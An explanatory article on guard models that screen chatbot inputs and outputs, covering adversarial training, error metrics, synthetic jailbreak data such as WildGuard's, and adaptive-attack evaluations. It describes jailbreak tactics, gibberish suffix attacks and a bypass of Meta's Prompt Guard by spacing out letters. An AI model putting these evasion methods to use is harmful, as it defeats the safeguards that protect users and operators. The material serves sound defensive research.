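# Adversarial training of guard models and how far its robustness gains hold

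## What is a guard model, and what does it mean to train one adversarially?

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens the text going into or out of a large language model and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guards to catch harmful requests, such as those for weapon instructions, and harmful answers that the chatbot produces despite its own safety training. Some users try to get around guards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model or its guard let through content that policy forbids. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input, for instance on a web page that the model will process, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's.

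Adversarial training is a common response to both. Developers collect or generate inputs made to fool the guard, label them correctly, and train the guard on them. Many report large gains in robustness, but it is much less clear how far those gains hold once an attacker targets the retrained guard.

### Where a guard sits and what it returns

A guard can sit before the model, after it, or both. Before the model, it checks the user's prompt and can stop a request before the model answers. After the model, it checks the response, usually along with the prompt, because whether a sentence like "two spoonfuls should be enough" is harmless depends on the question. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guards from the Chinese company Alibaba, finds that public benchmarks are less consistent with one another about prompts than about responses. The team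 suspects this is because some benchmark authors let borderline prompts pass and trust the model to answer safely, while others want to stop the risk at the prompt.

One version of Qwen3Guard, called Stream, checks both prompts and responses. The user's prompt goes to the chat model and the guard at the same time, and the guard labels it. If the conversation continues, the guard then labels every token (a word or piece of a word) as the chat model produces it. To avoid false alarms, it flags a response only when it labels two tokens in a row as problematic. On 813 responses in which human annotators had marked the first problematic sentence, the guard's first flag fell inside that sentence nearly 86% of the time. Because Stream judges text before it is complete, its average accuracy was about two points lower than that of the version that waits for the whole response.

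A guard model outputs at least a label. Qwen3Guard's standard version writes three lines for a response: a safety label, a harm category, and whether the response is a refusal. Other guards return a number, and some return a written explanation. The developer's software, not the guard, acts on a flag, for example by refusing, logging the exchange, or passing the text to a slower and better model.

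Guards also differ in where their definition of harm comes from. Most use a fixed list of categories learned in training, so a developer who wants a different policy must retrain the guard. A fixed list is awkward because the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the August 2026 announcement of a guard whose weights anyone can download. Shieldstral therefore takes the policy as part of its input. Each request contains an instruction that sets the context and level of strictness, a yes/no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content to judge.

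### Small encoders and fine-tuned language models

Most guard models use one of two designs. One is the encoder classifier, which processes the whole text in one pass and scores it for a set of labels without writing any text. It represents each token using the tokens both before and after it. These models can be very small. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which labels a prompt "benign" or "malicious", has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the pieces in parallel.

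The other design starts with a language model that can already write and follow instructions, and fine-tunes it to answer moderation questions. Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.19 million labelled samples. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, and its technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), reports roughly 54.1 million training samples, most of them from publicly available safety datasets that the developers converted into the same question format. The largest well-known example is gpt-oss-safeguard, with versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as taking a written policy and a piece of content, and returning a verdict with its reasoning. A guard that writes out an analysis before or with its verdict, as this one does, is a reasoning guard.

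The argument for encoders is mostly about efficiency. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Encoders Suffice?* that judging a text requires understanding it but not generating new text, so using a text generator seems wasteful. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) report that their encoder, with 0.3 billion parameters, had an average F1 score (explained in the next part) of 87.7 across five benchmarks of harmful prompts. The best of the guards they compared, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 89.4. The encoder ran with up to 17 times lower latency. Its score is strong for a model of its size, but the test prompts came from existing benchmarks, so the similar scores don't establish how the designs compare under deliberate attack.

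Large reasoning guards are flexible but slow. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone. In practice, the two kinds of guard are used together. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over all text and passes only the text they flag to an internal reasoning model.

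### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most guards compute a score first and a verdict second. Shieldstral shows the step plainly. At the point where it would write its answer, the model has an internal number for every token it could write next. The software takes just two of these, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and computes

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

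The score lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the difference between the two numbers. Equal numbers give 0.5, and a "yes" number that is 2 higher gives about 0.88. If the question was whether the text violates the policy, a score above the threshold counts as a violation. *Shieldstral* uses a threshold of 0.5, as does GLiGuard for its harm categories, but developers can choose a different one.

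The choice matters because it moves two error rates in opposite directions. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. In the following example, whose counts are all invented, a developer tests a guard on 200 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. An attacker tries each harmful request in its original wording and in nine adversarial rewrites, which reword or disguise the prompt so that its intent stays the same but a classifier is more likely to mislabel it.

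| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged in original wording (of 200) | Harmless requests flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests with at least one of ten attempts through (of 200) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 100 | 95% | 10% | 50 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 30 | 85% | 3% | 90 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 130 | 5 | 65% | 0.5% | 150 | 75% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 20 more harmful requests and wrongly flags 70 more harmless ones. The developer has picked another point on the same curve, without making the guard itself better or worse. Anyone claiming that training made a guard more robust therefore needs to report both the share of harmful requests it catches (its recall) and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, because a guard that flags everything has perfect recall.

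Attack success rate, in the last column, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt within the allowed budget gets through. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard misses 15% of the requests in their original wording, but the attacker succeeds on 45% of them because only one of ten attempts has to get through. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance, the rate would be $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. Attempts at the same request tend to fail or succeed together, so the rate usually falls between the single-attempt rate and the rate for independent attempts. An attack success rate means little without its budget. An attempt gets through a guard alone if the guard labels it "safe", but to get through a whole system it must also draw a harmful answer from the model behind the guard.

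Published tests often summarize these numbers as F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. In the middle row, 170 of the 200 flags are correct, so precision and F1 are both 85%. But precision depends on how much of the text is harmful. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the same guard at the same threshold would have a precision below 3%. Recall at a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on that share. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, recall is 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard, 97.5% for the larger model of the second version and 88.7% for the smaller one. Jeon and colleagues report the share of missed harmful responses separately from F1 because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

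No single threshold suits every policy. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow. To create it, the team trained pairs of classifiers, one that flagged text more readily than the other, and applied the label where the two disagreed. A developer can then count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which works like a coarse threshold. On the Aegis benchmark, which has a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation benchmark, it scored higher in loose mode, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode.

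### The min-max objective

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside. For a guard model it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

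Here $x$ is a text and $y$ is its correct label, safe or unsafe. $\mathcal{D}$ is the mix of texts the guard will receive, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that mix. $S(x)$ is the set of allowed disguises of $x$, including $x$ itself. $\theta$ denotes the guard's parameters. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the guard puts less probability on the correct label. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability.

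In the formula's inner step, an attacker searches the allowed disguises of each text for the one with the highest loss. In the outer step, the trainer adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of these worst-case losses. Suppose a harmful request has three possible wordings, and the guard assigns them harm probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.1. The losses are about 0.05, 0.36 and 2.30. Training on all three equally would minimize their average, which starts at 0.90. The min-max objective uses only the 2.30 loss, since an attacker would choose that wording.

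The appeal is that a small worst-case loss for an input guarantees that no disguise in $S$ fools the classifier. The guarantee does not cover disguises outside $S$. For images, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel by a small fixed amount, so that the picture looks the same to a person. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a typical limit of 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. A computer can check by subtraction whether an altered image is within bounds. It can also search the set efficiently, because pixel values vary smoothly and the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When Mądry and colleagues started such searches from 100,000 random points around the same image, all of them ended at similar losses, which suggests that they were coming close to the true maximum. Even with these advantages, the accuracy of their best networks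 under the strongest attacks tested was 89% on handwritten digits but only 46% on small colour photographs.

Text has no such measure. A disguise should count as allowed if it keeps the intent of the request, and the number of changed characters is a poor measure of intent. The Qwen Team's training data has pairs of prompts in which one changed word turns a question about making a bomb into one about making a cake. Conversely, an attacker can replace every word of a request, translate it, or wrap it in a story, and still ask for the same thing. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) lists the rough rules that earlier work on text attacks used, such as flipping a character, changing number or gender, or swapping in a synonym. A computer can search the set of changes these rules allow, but that set covers only a small part of what a person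 would try. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), an early attempt to train a text classifier adversarially, put no restriction on the adversarial examples.

Rando and colleagues go further and argue that jailbreaks have no meaningful bound of any kind, since a model should never produce harmful output, whatever the input. That argument holds for the chat model, but a guard on prompts is in a slightly better position. Its correct label depends on the input, and "same intent" is at least a coherent condition, even if no program can check it reliably. Finding the worst-case input is still hard, because text is discrete and gradients help much less than they do with pixels. Rando and colleagues note that people writing attacks by hand still outperformed automated methods at this. The label $y$ is also unreliable. When Jeon and colleagues had seven automated judges label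 over half a million model responses as harmful or safe, the judges' agreement was only about 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Three practices that share the name

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation for language, so developers approximate it. Their approximations differ so much that readers learn little from the label "adversarially trained" without further detail.

The simplest method is to add a fixed set of attacks to the training data once. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a guard on 86,759 examples, including roughly 15,800 adversarial prompts with harmful intent and about as many with harmless intent. Here the $S$ in the formula is limited to what the collectors gathered, and the inner search happens once, before the guard exists.

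A more faithful approximation generates attacks against the current guard during training. In *DARWIN* (2026), an attack program tries up to a fixed number of disguises on each text in a training batch. It stops at the first disguised version that the guard mislabels, and the guard trains on that version with the correct label. The program disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the guard cannot simply treat strange formatting as a sign of harm. Stopping at the first success saves computation, but the guard then trains on a disguise that works, not necessarily the most effective one.

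*CoDeL* (2026) compares training against a fixed set of attacks with training against an attacker that keeps adapting. It studies prompt injection against AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools), so its numbers do not carry over directly to guards. With the fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds of training, which left little to learn from, and later reached zero. With the adapting attacker, the rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. The lower final rate does not show that the fixed attacks produced the stronger defence, because the two rates measure success against different attackers, and the adapting one was far more capable. When the researchers froze the defence and let only the attacker improve, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

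The third practice, latent adversarial training, does not require written attacks. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes it, and the trainer disturbs these internal numbers directly. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version for a chat model. At several layers, an inner search adds the disturbance, limited in size, that most pushes the model towards a harmful answer and away from a harmless one. The outer step then trains the model to give the harmless answer anyway. As with images, the allowed disturbances form a set with a clear boundary, and the trainer can use gradients to search it. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies the method's main attraction as the computation saved by not generating prompts, but criticises existing versions for simulating too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. Some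 disturbances inside the boundary may also match no text that anyone could type, and a cleverly reworded prompt may fall outside it, so a guarantee about the internal numbers would not be a guarantee about prompts.

### What the attacker knows

How well this training works depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with the weights can inspect every internal value and compute gradients. An attacker who sees only scores can tell how close each version of a text came to passing, which makes it easy to improve the text gradually. An attacker who sees only the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", must work by trial and error. A still weaker attacker has no access to the model and writes attacks against a different one, hoping that they transfer. Access made a large difference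 for the image networks of Mądry and colleagues, for example, whose accuracy on colour photographs was 46% against attackers with the weights and 64% against attackers without them.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker has access to a guard's weights, because Qwen3Guard, Shieldstral, gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Prompt Guard 2 are all free to download. An attacker who suspects that a product uses one of them can test attacks on a local copy for as long as necessary. A company that keeps its guard private still reveals the guard's verdict whenever it visibly blocks a message.

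Many published evaluations involve no live attacker who could make use of access to the guard. They use a static test set, a fixed collection of attack prompts written without reference to the guard under test. Rao and colleagues built theirs from a held-out portion of the same synthetic data that supplied much of the training set, then had people check the labels. A high score on such a test is evidence that the guard learned the kinds of disguise in the collection. An adaptive attacker knows or queries the defended guard and adjusts the attack to it, learning from each failed attempt. In the card for the first version of its guard, *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta warned users that the model was not immune to adaptive attacks, even though its training data included results from red-teaming earlier versions, or deliberately trying to break them. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive tests the only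 convincing kind. Using them, they got past most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

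## How are jailbreaks and rewritten prompts turned into training data?

Developers usually generate the attacks they train a guard model on. They take a plain harmful request, have a language model disguise it, and give the disguised version the same label as the original. This produces tens of thousands of labelled attacks at little cost. If the disguise changes the intent of the request, however, the label is wrong. The training also helps in practice only if the disguises resemble those real attackers use.

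### From a plain request to a labelled attack

The best-documented case is WildGuard, a guard model that Rao and colleagues trained in 2024. It is old for the field, but its developers released the data, which researchers still train and test on.

Rao and colleagues first listed 13 kinds of harm, such as fraud and hate speech, and split them by hand into narrow topics. GPT-4 then wrote plain harmful requests on each topic, and software deleted near-duplicates. GPT-4 also wrote harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, like a question about the safest way to strike a match.

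A separate tool from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) then disguises both kinds of request. It uses jailbreak tactics mined from logs of real chatbot conversations, which are reusable tricks such as assigning the model a role or opening with a disclaimer. For each request, the tool picks two to seven tactics at random and has a language model reword the request to include them without changing what it asks for. Unlike the attack program in *DARWIN*, the tool does not query the guard being trained, so the guard may already recognise many of the disguised requests, even though the random selection makes them varied.

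WildTeaming uses two small classifiers to check whether a rewritten prompt keeps the intent of the original harmful request. One rejects off-topic rewrites, the other rejects low-risk ones, and the tool replaces whatever they reject. In an attack on one chat model, using both filters cut the average number of attempts needed for a success from 3.64 to 2.46, while the share of requests that eventually succeeded stayed at 95.1%. So the filters do remove weak attacks, but this test does not measure how many of the remaining rewrites keep the original intent, and the correctness of the labels depends on that.

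A rewritten prompt first takes the label of the original request. For examples that also contain a chatbot's response, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the prompt and the response, and recategorised examples that did not match the intended label. Annotators then checked 500 of these examples. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators on 92% of the labels for prompts and 82% of the labels for harmful responses.

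### When the label no longer fits

Rewriting a prompt can change whether it is harmful while its label stays the same. Suppose a language model is told to disguise a request for ways to talk a colleague into revealing a password. It might produce a request for a short story in which an office worker gets a suspicious phone call. The rewrite is no longer harmful but is still labelled unsafe, so a guard trained on it will tend to flag harmless stories. The opposite error can happen with a harmless request, such as one about how companies teach staff to recognise scam calls. If the rewrite asks the chatbot to play the caller and write a convincing script, it is harmful but still labelled safe, and the guard learns to let such scripts through.

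The risk in giving a disguised request the same label as the original depends on the disguise. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* separates wrapper attacks, which place other text around an intact request, from rewriter attacks, which reword the request itself. Reusing the original label is fairly safe for a wrapped request, because the original text is still there. WildTeaming rewords requests, so its labels need more checking.

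In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) checked some of WildGuard's training labels. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts, ran them on the rest, and picked prompts with an average predicted harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then labelled 1,275 of these prompts without seeing the original labels. The label changed for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% going from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, 18.7% went from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of plain ones. One would expect this direction because WildTeaming's filters catch harmful requests that have become harmless but not harmless requests that have become harmful.

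The team deliberately picked the hardest prompts, so these figures are not an error rate for the whole dataset. Not every change was a correction, either, and where several students labelled the same prompt, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.55 out of 1. Still, the new labels were somewhat better for training. When Ferrao and colleagues changed only the labels, the guard's average F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811.

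Some disagreements are about what a label means. *JavelinGuard* (2025) criticises WildGuard's test set for treating a student's request about translating a historical novel as a jailbreak. The prompt tells the model to override all earlier requests, but its purpose is harmless. WildGuard's data labels attack style and harm separately, so a prompt can be both adversarial and safe. A developer who merges datasets and treats "adversarial" as "harmful" would mislabel every such prompt.

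Newer pipelines do more to check their examples. *BARRED* (2026), which generates training data for custom policies, has language models debate whether an example is correct. Its ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) showed that this step was essential to the quality of the data. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) relies less on inherited labels. It gives 74 open language models the definition of a risk and has each write pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless, that share much of their wording, then verifies the results in a later stage. Such checks catch careless mistakes, but the checkers are also language models, so a disguise that misleads guards may mislead them too. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

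### What the adversarial prompts add to WildGuard

The disguised prompts make up nearly half of WildGuard's training examples. A prompt with responses counts twice in the table below, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer.

| Part of the training mix | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts written by GPT-4 | 22,575 | 26% |
| Plain harmless prompts written by GPT-4 | 8,948 | 10% |
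| Adversarial harmful prompts | 20,267 | 23% |
| Adversarial harmless prompts | 20,089 | 23% |
| Prompts and responses built around hard-to-classify refusals | 3,501 | 4% |
| Prompts from real chatbot users | 1,888 | 2% |
| Prompts from older datasets written by people | 9,491 | 11% |

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guard in commercial use, still disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, applying each new disguise to roughly equal numbers of both.

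Plain prompts matter as well. *WildTeaming at Scale* found that plain and disguised prompts could not replace each other in the safety training of a chat model, not a guard. After training on only the plain part of the safety data, the model complied with 57.5% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 1.7% after training on both parts. After training on only the disguised part, it complied with 20.8% of plain harmful requests from another benchmark, compared with 3.1% after training on both.

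To build WildGuard, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral language model to judge at once whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Using other base models changed the results only slightly. The team then retrained the guard several times, leaving out a different source of data each time. The scores below are F1 for detecting harmful prompts.

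| Training data | WildGuard's adversarial test prompts | All WildGuard test prompts | Average of five public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 85.5 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Without adversarial prompts | 77.1 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Without plain prompts written by GPT-4 | 85.7 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| Without prompts from real users | 84.6 | 88.7 | 83.9 |
| Without older datasets written by people | 84.5 | 86.8 | 84.8 |

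Removing the adversarial prompts from WildGuard's training data lowered its score on adversarial test prompts by 8.4 points. The best earlier open guard scored 74.5 on the same test, so most of WildGuard's lead came from the adversarial training prompts. Part of the drop may come from training on much less data, though removing the plain prompts, over a third of the training data, did not lower the score on this test.

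WildTeaming also disguised the adversarial test prompts, so the ablation shows that training on one generator's disguises helps a guard recognise new disguises from that generator. The adversarial training prompts added only 1.5 points on the public benchmarks, which come from other sources. They may still help against other attacks, because Rao and colleagues consider those benchmarks short of adversarial prompts.

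WildGuard's most quoted result also comes from attacks in a style it was trained on, that of WildTeaming. Rao and colleagues put the guard around a chat model and sent it 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, the dataset that accompanies WildTeaming. Without a guard, 79.8% of the attacks succeeded. With WildGuard checking prompts and responses, 2.4% did, while the share of 250 disguised harmless requests that the system refused rose only from 0% to 0.4%. Llama Guard 2, an earlier guard from Meta, left attack success at 53.1%, but as far as anyone outside Meta knows, it had not been trained on WildTeaming's style of attack. Meta did not publish its training data.

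In the chat-model experiments, training on WildJailbreak cut the attack success rate from 71.0% to 1.7% on disguised requests from the same generator. The protection partly carried over to an outside collection of jailbreak templates written by people, where the success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. The remaining rate was about eight times as high as on requests from the same generator.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that WildGuard's data and WildJailbreak draw on the same logs of user conversations, so a model trained on one may score too well on the other. To limit this effect, it uses 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share little wording with WildGuard's training set. Even two guards trained without WildGuard data scored 1.6 and 2.7 points lower on these prompts than on the full set. The selected prompts therefore seem harder in general, so a lower score on them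 does not by itself show that a guard benefited from the overlap.

The overlap also persists in current work. For one experiment, *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) pools WildGuard's released training and test prompts, samples 60,000 of them, and divides the sample into new splits. Training and testing on the same pool is reasonable for comparing methods, but it cannot show how a detector handles prompts from an unfamiliar generator. Pooling also makes the test labels less reliable. People labelled WildGuard's original test set, but that set is much smaller than the training set, so nearly all the pooled examples have labels from other sources.

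### Noise at the end of a request

A developer can avoid most label problems by adding text to a request without changing the request itself. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024), in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, did this for Adversarial Prompt Shield, a guard that uses a small encoder with 66 million parameters. They wanted to stop attacks that use an optimiser to find a suffix of apparent gibberish that makes a chat model answer a harmful request. Finding each suffix took between 61 and 102 seconds on average, which is slow for building a large training set.

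The team tried two quick ways to imitate fully optimised suffixes. They trained one version of the guard on dialogues and comments followed by random strings, each of which took less than a tenth of a second to make. For the other version, they also ran a simplified optimiser for a single round, which produced a suffix in about two seconds. These rough suffixes are too weak to break most chat models, but they look somewhat like fully optimised ones.

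Training with noise barely lowered F1 on ordinary text. The guard trained without noise averaged 73.9, and the two versions trained with noise averaged 73.5 and 73.4. When the team added random strings to the test texts, the guard trained without noise fell to 60.4, while the other two stayed above 73.

Kim and colleagues then attacked three chat models with properly optimised suffixes. The success rates below are for the whole system, not the guard alone.

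| Protection | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 25.0% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 22.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Guard trained with random strings | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Guard trained with rough optimised suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reported reduction of "up to 44.9%" is the drop from 44.9% to zero on Falcon, compared with using no guard. A third guard, trained on the real suffixes, also reached zero on all three models, so the harder-to-produce training data brought no visible advantage.

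The finished suffixes were new to both noise-trained guards, but their form was familiar. Training and test attacks both put a strange string after the request, and the rough suffixes came from a shortened version of the optimiser that made the test attacks. The harmful requests in both sets also came from AdvBench. The result is good evidence that an imitation made with little compute can prepare a guard for an attack of the same form that takes much more. It provides little evidence about attacks that reword the request, and Kim and colleagues note that their data covers only suffixes.

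The guard may have reached the perfect score in the last row by learning to flag the suffix itself. The team made rough optimised suffixes only for AdvBench, which contains no harmless requests, so in training this kind of suffix always came with the label "unsafe". The random strings are less open to this objection because the team also added them to harmless texts.

### Adding 270 specialist jailbreaks

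*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller addition than Kim and colleagues, who altered whole datasets. Its guard model, also called ExpGuard, covers finance, medicine and law, where technical terms can hide a harmful purpose. In finance, for instance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the assessed value of an asset. Someone asking how to obscure one may be seeking help with deception, which a guard that doesn't know the term could easily miss.

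The basic version trained on 56,653 examples. To label them, the team had three language models from different companies explain each example and assign it to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful". An example stayed only if at least two models chose the same category and the result matched the purpose the example was written for. Lack of agreement removed 4.8% of the specialist examples. On the financial part of the test set, the labels agreed closely with those of experts (0.89, where 1 is perfect), though the experts were authors of the paper. The rule also discards prompts that all three models consider harmful but each place in a different category, so the data loses some ambiguous cases.

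For ExpGuard+, the team retrained the guard with 270 additional jailbreaks on the three subjects, less than 0.5% of the enlarged training set. An automated attacker called AutoDAN-Turbo wrote them. The tests used 400 general harmful requests and 480 specialist ones, which the team disguised with four attack programs:

- AutoDAN-Turbo, which had also produced the 270 training examples
- CipherChat, which encodes requests
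- FlipAttack, which reverses text
- GASP, which adds generated suffixes

Choi and colleagues report that the original ExpGuard was only marginally better than WildGuard against specialist jailbreaks, while ExpGuard+ clearly outperformed all the guards they compared. The 270 examples came from only one of the four programs, WildTeaming, but apparently helped against the others too. This is better evidence of transfer than a test with WildTeaming alone would be.

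It is less clear what the guard learned from them. The test measured the share of harmful prompts that each guard flagged, but it didn't include harmless prompts disguised by the same four attack programs. Some older guards in the test, including Llama Guard 3, flagged more of the harmful prompts once they were disguised. Choi and colleagues suspect that these guards missed the technical meaning of the original prompts and reacted to the odd format of the disguised ones. ExpGuard+ may have gained partly in the same way, and only a test with disguised harmless prompts could rule that out. The attack programs also targeted a chat model, not ExpGuard+.

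### Repairing the guard's internal representations

Retraining a whole guard takes a lot of compute and can change its behaviour on ordinary text. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the guard's own parameters fixed and trains small added parts, called adapters, to undo an attack's effect inside the model.

Lv and colleagues first looked for where attacks disrupt Llama Guard. The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through 32 layers. Attacks shifted the embeddings from the start, but the model's leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe" stayed much the same for original and attacked text up to layer 27 and diverged only in the last five layers. Attention, which determines how much weight each token gets, also became more diffuse, so the words that revealed the harm counted for less. They concluded that the most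 efficient place to intervene was at the start, before the shift could spread.

Their main adapter replaces each embedding $x$ with

$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\, W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x).$$

Here $W_1$ compresses the 4,096 numbers to 512, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ expands the result back to 4,096. The model adds this output to the original embedding as a correction. The number $\gamma$ controls the correction's size and starts at or very near zero, so the guard initially behaves as it did before. Training then adjusts $\gamma$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ so that the correction counteracts the attack. Other small parts adjust the attention weights at every fifth layer, and a filter smooths rapid variation in the early layers. Together they add less than 0.1% to the number of parameters and about 2% to the running time.

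Training used only 600 examples, half of them original texts and half attacked versions with added suffixes, swapped words or rewritten sentences. It moves the adapted guard's output towards the original guard's output, which is used instead of a separate label. This can correct errors only if the original guard classifies the text before the attack, since copying its output on the attacked text would reproduce the mistake. The published formula does not state explicitly which version the original guard classifies.

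Lv and colleagues tested the result with 12 attack methods on three datasets. The table shows Llama Guard 3's accuracy, with accuracy under attack averaged over the 12 methods.

| Dataset | Attacked text, original guard | Attacked text, with adapters | Unattacked text, original guard | Unattacked text, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 100% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
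| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 100% | 92% |

Much of the accuracy came from the attention corrections. On five of the attacks on BeaverTails, accuracy ranged from 58% to 72% with the embedding adapter but no attention corrections, and from 94% to 98% with corrections at every fifth layer.

The perfect scores on unattacked text partly reflect how the team chose its labels. It trusted a label only when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check all agreed. Llama Guard 3 could hardly be wrong on examples selected this way, so the eight-point drop measures departures from the original guard's verdicts on fairly clear cases. The drop may be different on borderline text, where the original guard also makes mistakes.

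The test attacks were also familiar, because the 600 training examples came from the same three datasets and included all three broad kinds of attack. Lv and colleagues do not say whether they reran the attack methods after adding the adapters. If they reused texts built to fool the original guard, the gain of roughly 90 points on two of the datasets shows that the adapters can undo those particular changes, but a new search might still find others that fool the adapted guard. Protection was uneven even against familiar attacks. Two methods that rewrite whole sentences were the most effective against the adapted Llama Guard 3, which correctly judged only 73% and 66% of their AdvBench texts.

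## Why did spacing out letters defeat Meta's Prompt Guard?

Meta trained its first Prompt Guard on a large collection of known attacks, but a very simple attack still got past it. In July 2024, a security researcher put spaces between the letters of harmful prompts and removed the punctuation, and the guard missed almost all of them. Because Meta had published the guard's weights, outsiders could work out much of the cause.

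### What Meta trained the guard to detect

The first version, Prompt-Guard-86M, labeled each text benign, injection or jailbreak. Meta used "jailbreak" for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions and "injection" for commands that seemed out of place, such as a line on a web page telling a chatbot to recommend a certain product. In *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta advised developers to act only on the jailbreak label for messages from users, who normally give a chatbot instructions, and on both labels for text from third parties.

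Meta built Prompt Guard by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder from Microsoft. On test data from the same sources as the training data, it flagged 99.9% of jailbreaks and 99.5% of injections, with false positive rates below 1%. On jailbreaks from a separate source, it flagged 97.5%, with a false positive rate of 3.9%. On machine translations of that set, the rates were 91.5% and 5.3%. It did worst on instructions hidden inside documents, flagging 71.4% of them. These tests varied the source, language and placement of the attacks, but Meta described none that altered their spelling or spacing.

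### The test on 450 prompts

Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence, found the flaw while auditing the new model. The company reported it to Meta and published *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* on 29 July 2024. Priyanshu ran 450 harmful prompts from a public benchmark through the guard, first as written and then with the letters spaced and the punctuation removed. The guard flagged all 450 originals but only one (0.2%) of the altered versions. He made the same change to every prompt and did not need to tailor it to each one.

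The guard's perfect score on the original prompts is less impressive than it looks, because the test included no harmless prompts to check for false alarms. SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* divides the 450 prompts into 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks, and reports that the guard labelled a plain question about making a bomb as an injection. That question is harmful, but it contains no out-of-place command, so the guard may have labelled many ordinary requests as injections too. If the 433 and 17 are the guard's own labels, a developer who followed Meta's advice for user messages would have stopped only 17 of the prompts even without the spaces. Still, adding spaces changed the guard's verdict on 449 prompts without changing their meaning.

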